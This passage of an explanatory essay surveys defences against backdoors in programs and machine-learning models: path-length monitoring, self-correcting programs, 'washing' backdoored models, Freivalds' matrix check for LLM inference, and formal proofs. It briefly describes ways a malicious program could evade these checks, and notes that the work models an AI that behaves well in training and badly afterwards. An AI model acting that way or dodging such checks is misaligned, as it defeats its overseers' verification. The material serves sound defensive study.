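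Some defences examine how a function computes its answer instead of relearning the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input, and only about one random input in a million follows a given path of 20 questions. Suppose the altered tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in 2^40. The two trees' paths for the trigger must then contain at least 40 questions between them, since otherwise too many other inputs would follow both paths and get different answers. If the original tree has 1,000 end points, a random input takes a path of 20 or more questions in it less than 0.1% of the time. A randomly chosen trigger will therefore almost always take a path of more than 20 questions in the altered tree, and the defender can detect it by counting them.

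A similar monitor for ordinary code, one that stops the program whenever it takes an extremely rare path, can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. At every step of the formula, every combination of values occurs at least one-eighth of the time, so no single step looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

Drawing the trigger at random in the second step favours the defender. Someone who plants a fault in a program usually chooses both the program and the trigger. With that freedom in the game, an attacker could start with a function that already had a special case at the trigger and alter it by moving the special case elsewhere, so the defender could do no better than guess. The researchers study the game partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, and they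 acknowledge that nothing would ensure a random trigger in that case either.

### Why readable code gives less cover

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor in ordinary source code can escape a careful reader. The full-access constructions hide a secret among thousands of numbers that an honest trainer would also have drawn at random. A sorting function contains no such numbers, so a hash or signature check would stand out in it. Scrambling the code would hide the check, but a tester can see the scrambling and reject the code.

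The theorems don't guarantee that someone reading the code will find a backdoor, either. An overflowing counter like FFmpeg's contains no secret and looks like an honest mistake. Backdoors can also hide in some programs as they can in a model, because those programs include trained weights or long tables of supposedly random constants. For such tables, a tester can adapt the remedy for dishonest training by generating the constants themselves.

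### Correcting a program without finding its fault

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described a way to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. It works for functions with a suitable structure. The simplest such structure is linearity, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Instead of running the program P on x, the tester picks a random r and calculates P(x + r) − P(r).

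Suppose P should multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits, for inputs from 0 to 99. A backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 94 when the input is 42. To get the answer for 42 anyway, the tester picks a random r, say 15, and subtracts P(15) from P(57). The program returns 5 for 15 and 99 for 57, so the result is 94, which is correct. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so x + r is equally likely to be any input, whatever x is. The result is wrong only if r is 42 or 0, because only then does the tester run P on 42 itself.

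In general, let e be the share of inputs on which P is wrong. P is wrong on r with probability e and on x + r with probability e, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2e. This holds for every x, including the trigger, because the attacker can choose x but not r. If the trigger is one 64-bit number, which ordinary tests would almost never hit, the corrected program fails on it about once in 2^63 tries.

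Ordinary testing then only has to show that the program is right on most inputs. If the program passes 300 tests against known answers, the 3/n rule puts e below 1% with 95% confidence, so each corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the tester repeats the calculation with 11 different values of r and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in 30 million.

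A tester without known answers can check linearity on random pairs of inputs by comparing P(x) + P(y) with P(x + y). *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves, for functions of bits, that if this check fails on 1% of pairs, then for every x, about 96% of the choices of r give the same corrected answer.

However, a program that multiplies by 14 instead of 7 is also linear, so it passes every time. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a further test that closes this gap by comparing neighbouring inputs. In the example, P(z + 1) should exceed P(z) by 7, again wrapping around at 100.

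Other functions need more calls. To multiply x by y, the tester splits each number at random into two parts, has the program compute the four products of the parts, and adds them up, with a correction if the split wrapped around. Warmbrand gives a version that tolerates errors on one input in 16. Reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million takes about 660 calls. If the program is wrong on only one input in a billion, a single round of four calls gives a wrong answer at most four times in a billion.

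Squaring modulo a large prime, which is closely related to the OpenSSL routine with the lost carry, satisfies x² = 3(x + r)² − 3(x + 2r)² + (x + 3r)² for any r. By choosing r at random, the tester can therefore compute any square from the squares of three random inputs. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes a method of this kind by Richard Lipton that works for every low-degree polynomial.

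Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* that hardware and software should contain checkers and correctors that run all the time, an idea applied to backdoors only much later. For division, a corrector can multiply both numbers by the same random factor, which leaves the quotient unchanged apart from rounding and would usually move the divisor out of the ranges that could trigger the Pentium bug.

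The proofs assume that P always gives the same answer to the same input. But a malicious program could store its last two inputs and subtract r from x + r to recover the tester's real input, x. It could also work correctly until a certain date. The tester can prevent the first attack by sending the two inputs to separate copies that can't communicate, and the second by controlling the clock the copies read. Correction also doesn't prevent side effects.

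### Washing a backdoored model

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply self-correction to models with undetectable backdoors. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simple formula fails for most models because their inputs don't wrap around. If valid inputs fill a bounded region, x + r may fall outside it. Even when x + r stays inside, the attacker's choice of x affects where it is likely to fall, and the model may be wrong there.

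The researchers instead draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, so the model is probably accurate at both. If the true function is linear, the tester can use the model's answers at these points to calculate the answer at x. Suppose the points lie 4 and 8 units from x, on the same side, and the model's answers there are 30 and 38. The answer falls by 8 between the farther point and the nearer one, so it should fall by another 8 over the remaining 4 units, giving 22 at x. The tester repeats this with new points and takes the median to remove the occasional wild value.

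The correct method draws the second point from the line in a way that favours points far from x, because an even draw would put too many points close to x. In a ten-dimensional ball, only 1/1,024 of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If x is at the centre, an even draw along the line would put half the points in that small region, so an attacker could affect half the draws by corrupting it.

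The process amplifies small errors. In the example, if each of the model's answers may be off by 1, the result may be off by 3. With n input variables, the error can grow by a factor proportional to n, and an attacker can choose where the result falls within that margin. A refined version reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and removes any systematic bias, if the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

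The basic method needs no new training data, and the number of calls it makes to the model doesn't depend on n. Training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. The researchers also give methods for polynomials and for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

The security assumptions concern only the true relationship between inputs and labels. The model must also be accurate on average, but the tester can measure that with a small sample. An earlier defence from the 2022 work averages the model's answers over points near x. This protects against small changes to an input, but an attacker targeting a particular x can corrupt the model's answers at x and all the points near it without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

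Few people would pay for a model if they already believed the true relationship was close to linear. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models, but nobody knows of a comparable structure for tasks such as recognising faces or writing code.

### Checking a matrix product as it arrives

For some tasks, checking an answer is much faster than calculating it. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the tester picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates B times r and then A times the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products takes only n² multiplications.

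Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but suppose the program returns a matrix C with 13 in place of 12. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (0, 3) and A times that is (6, 12), while C times r is (6, 13). The results differ, so the tester rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the tester misses the error.

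A single check misses a wrong product at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the check to a matrix product from a language model, gives a short proof. If C is wrong, the difference D between the true product and C has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. With every other entry of r fixed, changing the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of D times r by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero. The check therefore exposes the error for at least half of all possible r.

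Twenty independent checks all miss a wrong product with probability at most about one in a million. *Maverick* (2026) notes that in arithmetic modulo a prime p, a single check misses with probability at most 1/p if the tester draws the entries of r from all p values.

The rarity of the trigger doesn't matter because the check randomizes r, not the matrices. If an attacker supplies the one pair of matrices that triggers a backdoor, the check rejects the wrong product just as reliably as any other. But the tester must pick r after the program has returned C, because a program that had access to r in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes the check.

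For matrices with 10,000 rows, twenty checks take about 0.6% as many multiplications as the product. The saving in time is smaller, because processors multiply two large matrices more efficiently than they multiply a matrix by a single column. In tests on current chips, *Kernel Contracts* (2026) found that running ten checks one after another added 3% to 12% to the running time even for matrices with 16,384 rows or more, and made small multiplications several times slower. Combining the ten columns into one narrow matrix was much faster.

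Running a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, so a client could use this check on a rented computer. But ordinary processors round their results, so an honest answer may not match exactly. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a variant that accepts differences up to a limit measured on honest runs, so it also accepts wrong answers within that limit. The check doesn't cover other steps, such as taking exponentials. And it shows only that the computer multiplied the given weights correctly, so it would accept every answer from a model whose weights contain a backdoor.

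### Tasks with only part of the structure

Most programs lack the structure needed for self-correction, and their answers can't be checked quickly. For example, no formula gives the right picture for one video file from the pictures for other, random files, and a tester can't confirm that a frame is right without decoding it.

For some tasks, inputs can be only partly randomised. Adding the same number r to every element of a list, sorting it, and subtracting r again gives the same result as sorting the list directly, as long as nothing overflows. If r is drawn from a wide range, this defeats a backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit number, because that number almost never reaches the function. But the differences between elements stay the same, so an attacker who expects this defence can make the trigger depend on the second element minus the first. Full protection requires each input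 that reaches the program to be random in every respect, as it is for a linear function.

A tester also has to know the rule that correct answers obey, but this takes less skill than writing the program. Someone who could not write a fast multiplication routine can still split numbers, add four products and take a vote. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld required a tester or corrector to do less work than any correct program for the function, not counting its calls to the program under test. According to Warmbrand, this ensures that the tester or corrector does something different from computing the function directly. It is then less likely than a second full program to repeat the programmer's mistakes.

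### Proof in place of sampling

A formal proof derives a program's behaviour from its code, so the q/N bound doesn't apply to it. If someone proves that a sorting function returns the same elements in ascending order for every possible list, no secret number can make it return anything else. Proof works even against a trigger locked with a signature. The tester can't produce the input that triggers the wrong output, but that input exists, so the claim that the function sorts every list correctly is false and has no valid proof.

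The tester can therefore ask the author for a proof and reject the program if the author doesn't supply one. A small, trusted program can check each step of the proof, as one does for the C compiler CompCert. An honest author may also fail to supply a proof, because a proof of correctness is, as Warmbrand says, nearly always far more complex than the program. A missing proof is a reason not to rely on the code, but it doesn't show that the code contains a backdoor.

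A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. A function proved to sort correctly may still copy every list to a hidden file, unless the tester also demands a proof that it opens no files. A proof also assumes that the compiler and processor behave as described, so a correct division program would still have given wrong answers on a faulty Pentium.

Writing down the right property is easy for sorting and hard for most large programs. A complete statement of what an H.264 decoder should output would be long and complicated. A tester can instead try to prove something narrower, such as that the decoder never writes outside its own memory. The proof attempt would have failed on FFmpeg's slice table, even if nobody had thought of a frame with 65,536 slices. But a successful proof would not rule out a backdoor that replaced one frame of a video with another.
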